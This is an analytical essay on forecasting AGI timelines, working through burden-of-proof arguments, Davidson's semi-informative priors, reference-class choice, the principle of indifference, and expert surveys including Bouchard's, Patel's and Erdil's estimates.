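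Someone whose prediction failed has a burden of proof when making a similar one. They should say which assumption was wrong and why the new prediction doesn't depend on it. When Good moved his date from 1978 to 1994, for example, the new date alone didn't show what had been wrong with the old one. A sceptic who replaces one supposed limit with another should give the same kind of explanation. Demski worried that "creativity" could come to mean whatever AI hasn't done yet, which would let a doubter keep being wrong without having to admit it.

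People bear much less of this burden for what others have said. A modern believer didn't make Simon's predictions and doesn't use his methods, but should still be able to say why extrapolating from current progress is better than extrapolating from chess was. Likewise, Benson-Tilsen isn't responsible for what Pinker said about neural networks, but he relies on a similar judgement, that a visible weakness reflects something fundamental, and such judgements have often been wrong.

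Predictions can also be too vague to prove wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge. In the 1970s the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that human-level AI might take between five and 500 years, which was sensible but almost impossible to refute. Benson-Tilsen's three predictions are more useful, although people could argue for a long time about what counts as insightful science or how much help a model may have had.

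One commenter on the 2025 debate proposed a more exact test. The commenter doubted short timelines because models were so bad at acting on their own, citing Claude's terrible decisions when it ran a small vending business. The commenter would become at least 75% confident in short timelines if models could act competently on their own, and completing realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours would count. Models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so by that test the commenter should now be much closer to Demski's view.

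Demski has made a similar commitment. He expects the money for ever larger training runs to start running out between 2028 and 2030. If nothing extraordinary has happened by then, he will expect slower progress and count the disappointment as evidence against deep learning itself.

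## Which side starts with the burden

If a burden of proof is a low prior probability, as Pigliucci and Boudry hold, then its size can be calculated. Someone who starts at 20% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 1% needs a ratio of 99, so it matters a great deal how the starting probability is chosen.

### "That's too wild"

In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky looked for the source of such numbers. He was defending a forecast that many people found hard to take seriously, which put the chance of transformative AI arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He used "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, systems that can automate all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Such systems would come close to AGI, though they might be bad at work unrelated to research.

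A common response is that this claim is too wild to believe without extremely good arguments. Karnofsky at first reacted that way himself. He suggests that people who react this way usually have some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely, whatever the detailed arguments. For example, if a founder says that their startup will be the next Google, a listener can reply that almost none of the huge number of startups end up like Google. This gives the founder's claim a low prior probability, which the founder can try to overcome by explaining what is different about this startup.

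Translating a feeling into a number is useful because people can check a number more easily. Karnofsky went through several simple views of AI that might lead someone to a low number.

### A special century

One way to arrive at a low prior is to count centuries. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, in the sense that AI might soon lead to a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If their future is as long as their past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior probability that this one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

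Karnofsky replies that anyone who expects billions of years of civilisation must also think that people now live very near its beginning, which makes the present more likely to matter. If people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a one in 1,000 chance of being when the launch happens. Raising that chance to 15% for this century requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, and raising it to 30% requires a ratio of about 430. Karnofsky accepts that this is still a burden and offers some evidence towards meeting it, including that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

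The low prior depends on treating all centuries as equal. If they were weighted by economic growth instead, the last two would outweigh all the others combined. The argument is also more about what AI would lead to than about whether it will arrive. Karnofsky's 15–30% is lower than his two thirds because it also requires that something other than ordinary humans soon becomes the main force in world events, and that this force can build a lasting civilisation. He gives each of these steps at least a 50% chance. A person could reject both and still expect AGI by 2060.

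### Growth and past hype

Another simple view is that the world doesn't change that fast. The economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, whereas the kind of AI Karnofsky describes might double it in a year. If such a change were coming, we would expect growth to be speeding up already, and in 2021 it wasn't. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of such AI by 2036.

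He answers by looking further back, over thousands of years in which growth has mostly accelerated. One model that projects this acceleration forward reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't rely on it as a forecast, because it fits the industrial revolution badly and people still debate whether the data show steady acceleration or several different periods. Fisher and Severini, however, cite a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But a doubter who treats the last 200 years as normal should still explain why they are a better guide than the thousands of years before them.

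Karnofsky also considers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. He argues that most of the excessive optimism about human-level AI came from one period, so he sees little reason for that history to place a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today.

He worries that priors like these are too general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he is suspicious of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This objection is weaker than it sounds. If people in 1,000 centuries follow a rule and it misleads only one of them, the rule is right for the other 999. It becomes a bad rule only when people keep to it despite strong evidence, and enough evidence can always overcome a prior above zero.

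### Counting the years of failure

People have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth founded the field, and their lack of success so far might seem to justify a low prior. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated how low that prior should be. He imagined a forecaster isolated since 1956 who has learned only how much time, research and computation have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI.

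Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value of this chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The forecaster reasons as if they had seen two extra years before 1956, one success and one failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66.

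The rule is too optimistic at the start, giving a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, by this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 91% chance of success within ten years. A forecaster in 1956 would have known that ambitious research projects rarely go that fast.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year chance $f$ that the forecaster chooses. After $n$ failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

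$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

With $f = 1/300$, it is as if the forecaster had seen 300 extra years with one success among them. After 64 real failures, the annual chance is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

$$\frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \cdots \times \frac{378}{379} = \frac{363}{379} \approx 96\%$$

so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4%. Laplace's rule, which is the case $f = 1/2$, gives about 20%. In general, the chance of success within the next $k$ years is

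$$\frac{k}{1/f + n + k - 1}$$

When $f$ is 1/300, the failures lower the annual chance only to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take about 300 years isn't surprised by 64 years without success. So decades of failure aren't a good reason for a very low probability. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from what the forecaster would have believed in 1956, before anyone had failed.

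The forecaster must also choose how much to learn from each failure. Someone who thinks AGI must be either fairly easy or extremely hard should learn a lot, while someone confident about the difficulty should learn little. Davidson allowed for this by dividing $n$ by a number $v$, which is 1 in the formulas above. If $f$ is 1/100, then 50 failures lower the annual chance to 1/150 when $v$ is 1, to 1/600 when $v$ is 0.1, and only to 1/105 when $v$ is 10. He favoured values between 0.5 and 1. With $f$ at 1/300, the estimate for 2036 varies only from 3.6% to 4.2% across that range.

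A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called this kind of model useless, arguing that there is no clear "first trial", let alone a sensible probability for it. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but the first-trial probability, $f$, is only a convenient way to state how long the forecaster expects the work to take. Setting $f$ at 1/300 means giving a 50% chance of success within 299 years, and a person can have an opinion about that without believing in a first trial. Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes very early success almost impossible. When he held the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100.

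### Counting researchers and computation

A year in the 1950s, with few researchers and feeble computers, hardly deserves the same weight as a recent one. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. He took the original 1/300 to suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, and estimated that AI research was growing at about 11%. At that rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 and the next 16 years as about 40, which gives

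$$\frac{40}{300 + 159 + 39} \approx 8\%$$

Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but with $f$ this low, the future attempts matter more.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single system. Davidson had to guess how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a certain score on ImageNet by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to about one doubling of research. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and a 13% chance if it cost $100 billion. After including estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, he arrived at about 15%.

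Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight to each of the three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from versions that made the failure to build AGI by 2020 more surprising. This produced his central estimates of the probability of AGI, 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

Karnofsky infers that forecasts like his own do not face an enormous burden of proof. He is clearly right about 2036, since raising the probability from 8% to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Raising it from 20% to two thirds by 2100 requires a ratio of 8, which is a substantial but ordinary burden.

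Karnofsky later went further in an email published as Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He described such priors as a way of "rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof", but also wrote that he didn't see how anyone could put the probability for this century below about one third. Davidson's central estimate is below one third, so someone who accepts it and isn't persuaded by the surveys and computation estimates Karnofsky also cites can consistently stay at 20%.

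### The same sum at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026 the number of failed years is 70. The simple version of the model, with calendar years as trials, then gives these figures:

| First-year chance | Next 16 years, from the end of 2020 | Next 16 years, from the end of 2026 | By the end of 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 12% | 7.8% |
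| 1/100 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Six more years of failure barely affect the chance of AGI in the next 16 years. The chance by 2036 falls mostly because less time is left. The same thing happens in Davidson's full model, where the central estimate for 2036 drops from 8.0% to 4.6% if nobody has built AGI by 2025.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of AI progress, including everything since GPT-3 in those six years, so the isolated forecaster would give the same 4% if AI had made no progress at all. His model therefore supplies a starting point rather than a forecast. Someone who starts at 4% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 23 to reach 50%, and would have to look for it in recent progress.

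Even whether anyone has succeeded depends on the definition of AGI. Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost, and no system does that yet. But Greg Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Chen and his co-authors think that language models already have human-level general intelligence. By their definitions, someone succeeded within the 70 years. With $f$ at 1/300, the chance of that was about 19%, so a success would be only mildly surprising. It would also be a reason to raise $f$ for the stricter kinds of AGI that nobody has built. Davidson acknowledges that his method is too rough to respond to small changes in the definition.

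### Choosing a reference class

Davidson chose $f$ using four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble the new one. He considered all of the resulting arguments fairly weak. The last column of the table applies his formula to the end of 2020.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/3000 and 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
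| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 8.9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies, for which he listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he also made a more cautious estimate of 1/300. His reviewers proposed other classes. One contained very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and making gold cheaply from lead. Another was based on the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing.

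AGI belongs to all these classes, and they have different rates of success. Probability theory doesn't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it lets each side in the scaling debate choose a record that supports its view. A doubter can point to past announcements that human-level AI was near, while a believer can point to tasks that critics said neural networks couldn't do. Choosing the most similar cases doesn't solve the problem, because the more closely a class resembles AGI, the fewer completed cases it contains.

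Some classes are still better than others. An insurer groups customers by age and smoking, rather than by the first letter of their surnames, because age and smoking affect how long people live. Likewise, a serious research effort makes a technology more likely to arrive, so a class defined by such efforts is informative. "Claims that sound wild" is a poorer class because it puts perpetual motion machines together with Moon landings. The comparison with startups is also flawed, because the market has room for only a few companies like Google, so most startups must fall short however good they are. No similar limit makes most new technologies fail.

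A good reference class can also go out of date. The 1/170 figure for mathematical conjectures comes from a time when people did nearly all the work, and AI has since solved several famous problems.

Davidson used several reference classes and weighted each by its relevance. This still takes judgement, and his first class alone allows answers that differ by a factor of 24, but it makes the judgement explicit. Anyone who assigns the burden of proof to the other side should at least be able to say which past cases they are basing that on.

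### Why 50% isn't neutral

Someone who distrusts every reference class may prefer to start at 50%, reasoning that they know nothing either way. This relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works well for dice because the faces of a die are physically alike, but for a question about AGI, the probability it gives depends on how someone words the possibilities.

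Under Laplace's rule, the probability of AGI depends on how a trial is defined, even when the period and the forecaster's knowledge stay the same. Before any failures, the rule gives a chance of $m/(m+1)$ that at least one of the first $m$ trials succeeds. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI in the first ten years of research under three definitions of a trial. If a trial is a year, there are ten trials and the chance is 91%. The chance is 83% if a trial is two years and 99% if it is a month.

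Rewording breaks the principle even without a formula. Someone who knows nothing about scaling might give a 50% probability to the claim that it can produce AGI. But one could also list four possibilities:

- Scaling present networks can produce AGI.
- Learning from data can produce AGI, but scaling present networks can't.
- Some machine could be generally intelligent, but learning from data can't produce one.
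- No machine could be generally intelligent.

If these are equally likely, the probability that scaling can produce AGI is only 25%, while the probability that some machine could be generally intelligent is 75%. Each would have received 50% if treated as a separate yes-or-no question. Dates cause the same problem. If a person who knows nothing about when AGI will arrive gives 50% to AGI by 2036 and also 50% to AGI by 2046, they imply that there is no chance it will arrive between those dates.

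Doubters use the principle of indifference too. They get a prior of one in 100,000 that this century is the most important by giving every century an equal chance, and that number changes if they count something other than centuries.

To address this, Davidson sets the probability for a fixed period, such as 10% for the first 20 years of research, and calculates the chance per trial from that. Dividing the period into months instead of years then makes almost no difference. But choosing the 10% requires some knowledge of how research projects go. Working on his model left Davidson suspicious of priors justified only by their simplicity or symmetry.

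### Inevitable and impossible

Fisher and Severini conclude that those who expect AI to transform society carry a "high argumentative burden", which is heaviest for those who call the change inevitable. On their account, anyone who says that AGI is on the horizon has to defend three claims:

1. Non-biological intelligence is possible, and people could recognise it.
2. The historical process stays much the same over the long term.
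3. Technology will keep progressing at an exponential rate.

Someone who calls the change inevitable has to be certain of all three. Being 99% sure that three independent claims are all true requires being about 99.7% sure of each. History gives little reason for that much confidence. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to technology and thought, and predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

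People who say only that AGI is likely shouldn't have to defend every claim on the list. AGI could arrive without anyone being able to recognise it. It also doesn't require endless exponential growth, because progress could slow down before reaching AGI or stop soon afterwards. The second and third claims matter much more to a forecast of runaway progress, like the inventor Ray Kurzweil's.

Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability reinforces itself, since companies and governments race to be first at something they think will happen anyway. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is. This counts against calling AGI inevitable, because an outcome that depends on what people choose to believe and do could have been different.

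They say less about the burden on the other side, though they hold that every position must answer the same kinds of questions and that science can't prove the answers. Many sceptics have a light burden because they assert little. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that long-range predictions about AI are worth making, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own analysis to ten years. A sceptic who names a limit has more to defend. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. By early 2025 the American figure was about 92% and still rising.

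The burden on someone who calls AGI impossible resembles the burden on someone who calls it inevitable, since both need near-certainty. John Searle's position, for example, requires that intelligence depend on some feature of living things and that no machine could have that feature or do without it. But the two burdens aren't equal, and which is heavier depends on whether the claim includes a date. With Davidson's central inputs as the prior, this is the evidence a person would need to become 99% sure:

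| Claim | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 20% | About 400 |
| AGI will not arrive by 2100 | 80% | About 25 |
| AGI will arrive eventually | 90% | 11 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | About 890 |

The figure for eventual arrival assumes that people keep increasing their efforts without limit, and Davidson chose the 10% for impossibility by intuition. With these numbers, someone who is sure AGI will come this century has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who is sure it won't. If there is no deadline, the heavier burden falls on anyone who says AGI is impossible.

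All four claims are about AGI by any method. Someone who says only that scaling can't produce it has less to prove than Searle, because another method could succeed even if scaling fails. For the same reason, someone who says scaling will inevitably produce AGI has more to prove than someone who says people will inevitably build it somehow.

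## How ignorance about intelligence should shape a forecast

Davidson's starting probabilities leave out any opinion about what intelligence is. Most people who follow the debate have such an opinion, even if they aren't confident in it. To use it in a forecast, they can estimate how soon AGI would arrive if each rival view were true, then weight the estimates by how plausible they find each view.

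### Combining rival hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster takes three possibilities seriously. Scale may be enough. A few ideas may be missing, of roughly the same size as those that researchers have found in recent years. Or a deep theory may be missing, as Deutsch believes. The forecaster might give these figures:

| Hypothesis | Probability that it is true | Chance of AGI within ten years if it is true | Contribution to the forecast |
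|---|---|---|---|
| Scale is enough | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| A few ideas are missing | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| A deep theory is missing | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

Each contribution is the product of the two figures before it, and the forecast is their sum:

$$(0.30 \times 0.80) + (0.40 \times 0.40) + (0.30 \times 0.05) = 0.415$$

That is about 42%, though the figures are only illustrations. The 80% figure is below 100% because money, data or electricity could run short even if scale would be enough in principle.

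This forecaster thinks scale probably isn't enough, but still gives AGI a 42% chance of arriving within ten years. These opinions conflict only if nobody will find the missing ideas in time, though people often argue as if they were incompatible.

The same figures show how much the forecaster would learn by waiting. If ten years passed without AGI, the forecaster would use Bayes' theorem to lower the probability that scale is enough from 30% to about 10%, and to raise the probability that a deep theory is missing from 30% to about 49%.

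### What near-certainty requires

A weighted average falls within the range of the numbers being averaged, so with the chances in the table, the forecast must be between 5% and 80% whatever the weights. Someone who thinks the probability of AGI within ten years is 95%, or less than 1%, must therefore disagree with the chances, not just the weights.

Suppose that AGI has a 97% chance if scale is enough, and that the other chances stay the same. To reach 95% overall, the forecaster then has to be at least 96% sure that scale is enough. They could be less sure if they expected the few missing ideas to turn up just as quickly, but then they could give only about a 2% probability that a theory is missing.

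Suppose AGI has no chance of arriving within ten years if a deep theory is missing. To put the chance of AGI in that period below 1%, a forecaster must still be more than 97% sure that one is missing. If they put all their remaining probability on scale being enough, that remainder can be no more than 1.25%.

Confidence that scaling will produce AGI and confidence that it won't both depend on strong beliefs about what intelligence requires, so "nobody understands intelligence" is a poor reason for either. The deadline also matters, because a forecaster doesn't need a theory of intelligence to give AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving within a week.

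### Whether ignorance makes AGI late

Benson-Tilsen inferred from his uncertainty that the probability of AGI should be spread over a long period. Spreading it this way still puts some probability on early dates. If someone spreads it evenly over the next 100 years, they give 10% to the next ten. Anyone who rules out those ten years is claiming to know something about when AGI will arrive.

The way to spread probability evenly also depends on the scale. Someone who can't tell whether AGI is years, decades or centuries away might give a third of their probability to the next 10 years, a third to the following 90, and a third to the 900 after that. Spreading it evenly by year over the same millennium would give the next 10 years only 1%. Neither forecast is neutral, because each depends on a choice of scale, just as a forecast of 50% depends on how the possibilities are divided.

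A surge of investment can concentrate the probability further. Suppose that AGI needs up to ten billion times as much computation as today's largest training run, and that a forecaster gives each of the ten tenfold increases an equal chance of being the one that produces it. If developers achieve four of these increases in the next ten years, then slow to one per decade because money runs short, the forecast is 40% for the first decade and 10% for each of the next six. So a forecaster who knows very little about how much computation AGI needs can still think it much more likely to arrive in the next decade than in any later one.

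Spending on AI infrastructure has surged. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Patel (no relation) that by the end of 2025 it accounted for most of America's economic growth. If the money runs short, as Demski expects, and AGI still hasn't arrived, people should lower their estimates of the chance that it arrives in the years that follow.

This argument depends on the assumption that more computation brings AGI closer. If AGI requires a deep theory that we don't yet have, building larger data centres won't produce it, though some of the money pays for researchers who might find it. The surge therefore raises the chances in the first two rows of the table much more than in the last.

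### Bouchard's one in a thousand

Few people have defended a very low estimate in as much detail as Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, and added that her best guess might be below 0.01%. She argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and that present systems learn far too slowly for scaling to compensate.

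Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. It imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top league. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. Even then, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

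She then gives five reasons why more data and computation won't compensate:

- Citing a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, she says that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the world's annual electricity supply and a million data centres.
- Models can't learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text.
- Many skills have left hardly any data to learn from. Privacy, for example, keeps most psychotherapy sessions unrecorded.
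- Real tasks keep changing, so a slow learner is always behind.
- Models generalise so weakly that, despite trillions of words of output, they had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

AlphaStar is a weaker example than the ratio suggests. It started as an untrained network, while a human player brings years of experience of seeing, planning and playing other games. A fairer comparison is with a trained model playing a new game, and GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Bouchard has still identified a real weakness, since even Patel agrees that people master new video games rapidly and that this is one of the key differences between them and current AI.

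The electricity calculation applies to only one way of improving models. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the data and network designs available from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly because people filtered it more carefully and generated more of it artificially. A commenter on Bouchard's post pointed out that nobody has calculated how much computation AGI needs, so nobody can say that the amount is physically out of reach.

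Bouchard's claim about novel ideas has fared worst. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel counts hundreds of important mathematical results by AI, including a Millennium problem that a model solved in 88 hours. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists he knew would have said it was time to panic if AI solved one of these problems. Bouchard could cite Ord, whom Patel quotes as saying there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. But she had written that even a millionfold increase in data and computation might not produce a first novel idea, and within a year models produced many without such an increase.

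Even if all five of her reasons were sound, they wouldn't justify 0.1%. Suppose AGI requires solving five separate problems, each with a 25% chance of being solved within seven years. If those chances are independent, the chance of solving all five is just under 0.1%, which is her figure. But most of her reasons stem from slow learning, so one better learning method could remove several of these obstacles together. If an advance that removes them all has even a 2% chance of happening in that time, the chance of solving all five is at least 2%.

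Bouchard also writes, about learning from video, that "we have no idea when it will be solved", and says she would have no objection to people who had no idea when AGI will arrive. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with being 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive "within seven years". She defends her forecast by noting that experts and skilled forecasters give median dates after 2045, which make hers look less extreme but give it little support. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, a median of 2050, seen from the end of 2025, implies a probability of about 18% by the end of 2032.

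The same commenter, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, told Bouchard about LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The panel's median member gave a 23% chance to a "rapid scenario" in which, by the end of 2030, AI can surpass the best human minds, write prize-winning novels and run companies. The commenter had given it perhaps 2% or 3%, but thought that just hearing about the panel should shift Bouchard's view. Bouchard replied that she would wait to see the survey.

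The commenter was right. If Bouchard thinks there is a 5% chance that the panel's estimate of 23% is right, that alone adds more than 1 percentage point to her own forecast. The panel's figure may be much too high, partly because the question offered only three scenarios, but to keep her forecast below 0.1% she would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the figure deserves no weight.

### "AGI 2027"

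Confident forecasts on the other side often come as dates without probabilities. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* is simply "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, Lee (2026) objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction a year later.

Benaich scores his old predictions, which is rare and to his credit. Of the ten he made the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition of AGI, almost any outcome could count as "partly right", because GPT-6 Astra already qualifies by some definitions and no system is likely to qualify in 2027 by others.

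Someone who is 95% sure that AGI, under a demanding definition, will arrive in 2027 leaves only a 5% chance for everything that could delay it, including a missing idea that takes two years to find. Patel and Kokotajlo both expect very fast progress, but neither is nearly that confident.

### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil moved less

Patel's forecasts have moved in both directions. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, and in 2025, on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance. His new date is 2030, because he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

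His main reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

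Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel that this will continue. He says models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely do school competition problems in 2024, but two years later they were settling questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while an AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can test by experiment.

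Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that models can't cheat on. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as pretraining loss, and could make others, such as how quickly a model trained only on texts from before 1700 works out general relativity. Pretraining loss is a weaker answer than he suggests, since it relates only loosely to a model's abilities. The relativity test is better, but a laboratory couldn't run it thousands of times a day.

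Patel still doesn't believe in strict scaling. He says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't edit his videos. But he now expects someone or something to find the missing ideas sooner. This change affects the table's row for a few missing ideas. If the chance of AGI in that row rises from 40% to 90%, the overall forecast rises from 42% to about 62%, even though the probability that scale is enough stays at 30%.

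Bouchard had already rejected this route, arguing that an AI able to do real research would have to be close to AGI itself, so it couldn't bring AGI any nearer. Patel answers that a narrow system that is good at experiments with measurable results would be enough. METR's finding supports Patel, though only for well-defined tasks, while Epoch AI's failed attempt to get models to invent a training method supports Bouchard.

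Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of Patel's evidence but draws a milder conclusion. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, he put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%. In such a singularity, AI keeps improving AI research with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, and the gains compound for many orders of magnitude before they taper off. Erdil doesn't think the evidence shows that the process would last that long. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as slow learning would then disappear fairly quickly.

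Erdil has also shortened his forecast. When Patel interviewed him in 2025, he thought AGI was three decades away, but his median for full automation is now 2040. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected a long wait because acting competently in the world might be a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. He still expects physical work to take time, but predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. That would greatly weaken Bouchard's example.

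### What AI researchers say when asked

Doubters often cite a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

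Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other systems with bodies, and 36% those in another chapter of the same report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the questions on AGI, not of all 475 respondents. The people who care most about a topic are the most likely to answer questions about it, and they may not think like their colleagues.

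The wording matters more. The question was about "current AI approaches", but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed this to language models. Respondents could also have read "scaling" in the strict or the broad sense. "Unlikely" might mean 5% or 40%, and the statement had no deadline. The forecaster in the table, who gives scale a 30% chance of being enough, could have ticked "unlikely" and still given AGI within ten years a 42% chance.

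The survey is also old for this field, since AAAI published it in March 2025, well before most of the results that changed Patel's mind. In April and May 2026, LEAP's members answered newer questions that defined AGI as a system that surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human would cost. Lee reports that their median date for AGI was 2050. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a still newer survey, from November, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, which someone could hold while giving AGI a 10% chance.

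### How rewording moves the date

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts shows how much researchers' forecasts depend on the question they are asked. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. When asked about *tasks*, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every one better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about *occupations*, they gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every one by 2116.

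In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Perhaps people imagine benchmarks when they read "task" and a surgeon or a teacher when they read "occupation". If the annual chance is constant, the 2047 median implies a 25% chance within ten years of the survey, and the 2116 median implies about 7%. Anyone who cites "what AI researchers expect" can therefore get either figure, depending on which question they use.

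The answers also change quickly. *Expert Opinions*, an appendix to an online textbook, quotes AI Impacts' finding that the expected dates had moved one to five decades closer since its survey the year before. Researchers can't have learned that much about the twenty-second century in a single year, so the later dates were probably never firm opinions.

### What a majority is worth

The AAAI survey is much weaker evidence than 475 independent opinions would be, because researchers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If each respondent independently had a 60% chance of being right about whether scaling can produce AGI, the split of 361 to 114 would favour the majority's answer by a likelihood ratio of $1.5^{247}$, which is more than $10^{43}$. If their opinions amounted to five independent ones, split four to one, the ratio would be only $1.5^{3}$, or about 3.4. That would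 lower a 50% probability that scale is enough to about 23%.

Even the 60% is a guess, because no one has had the kind of feedback on AGI forecasts that weather forecasters get every day. Researchers know a great deal about which methods have failed and why, so their doubts deserve some weight. But without a tested theory of intelligence, they can't use that knowledge to judge reliably networks that nobody has built.

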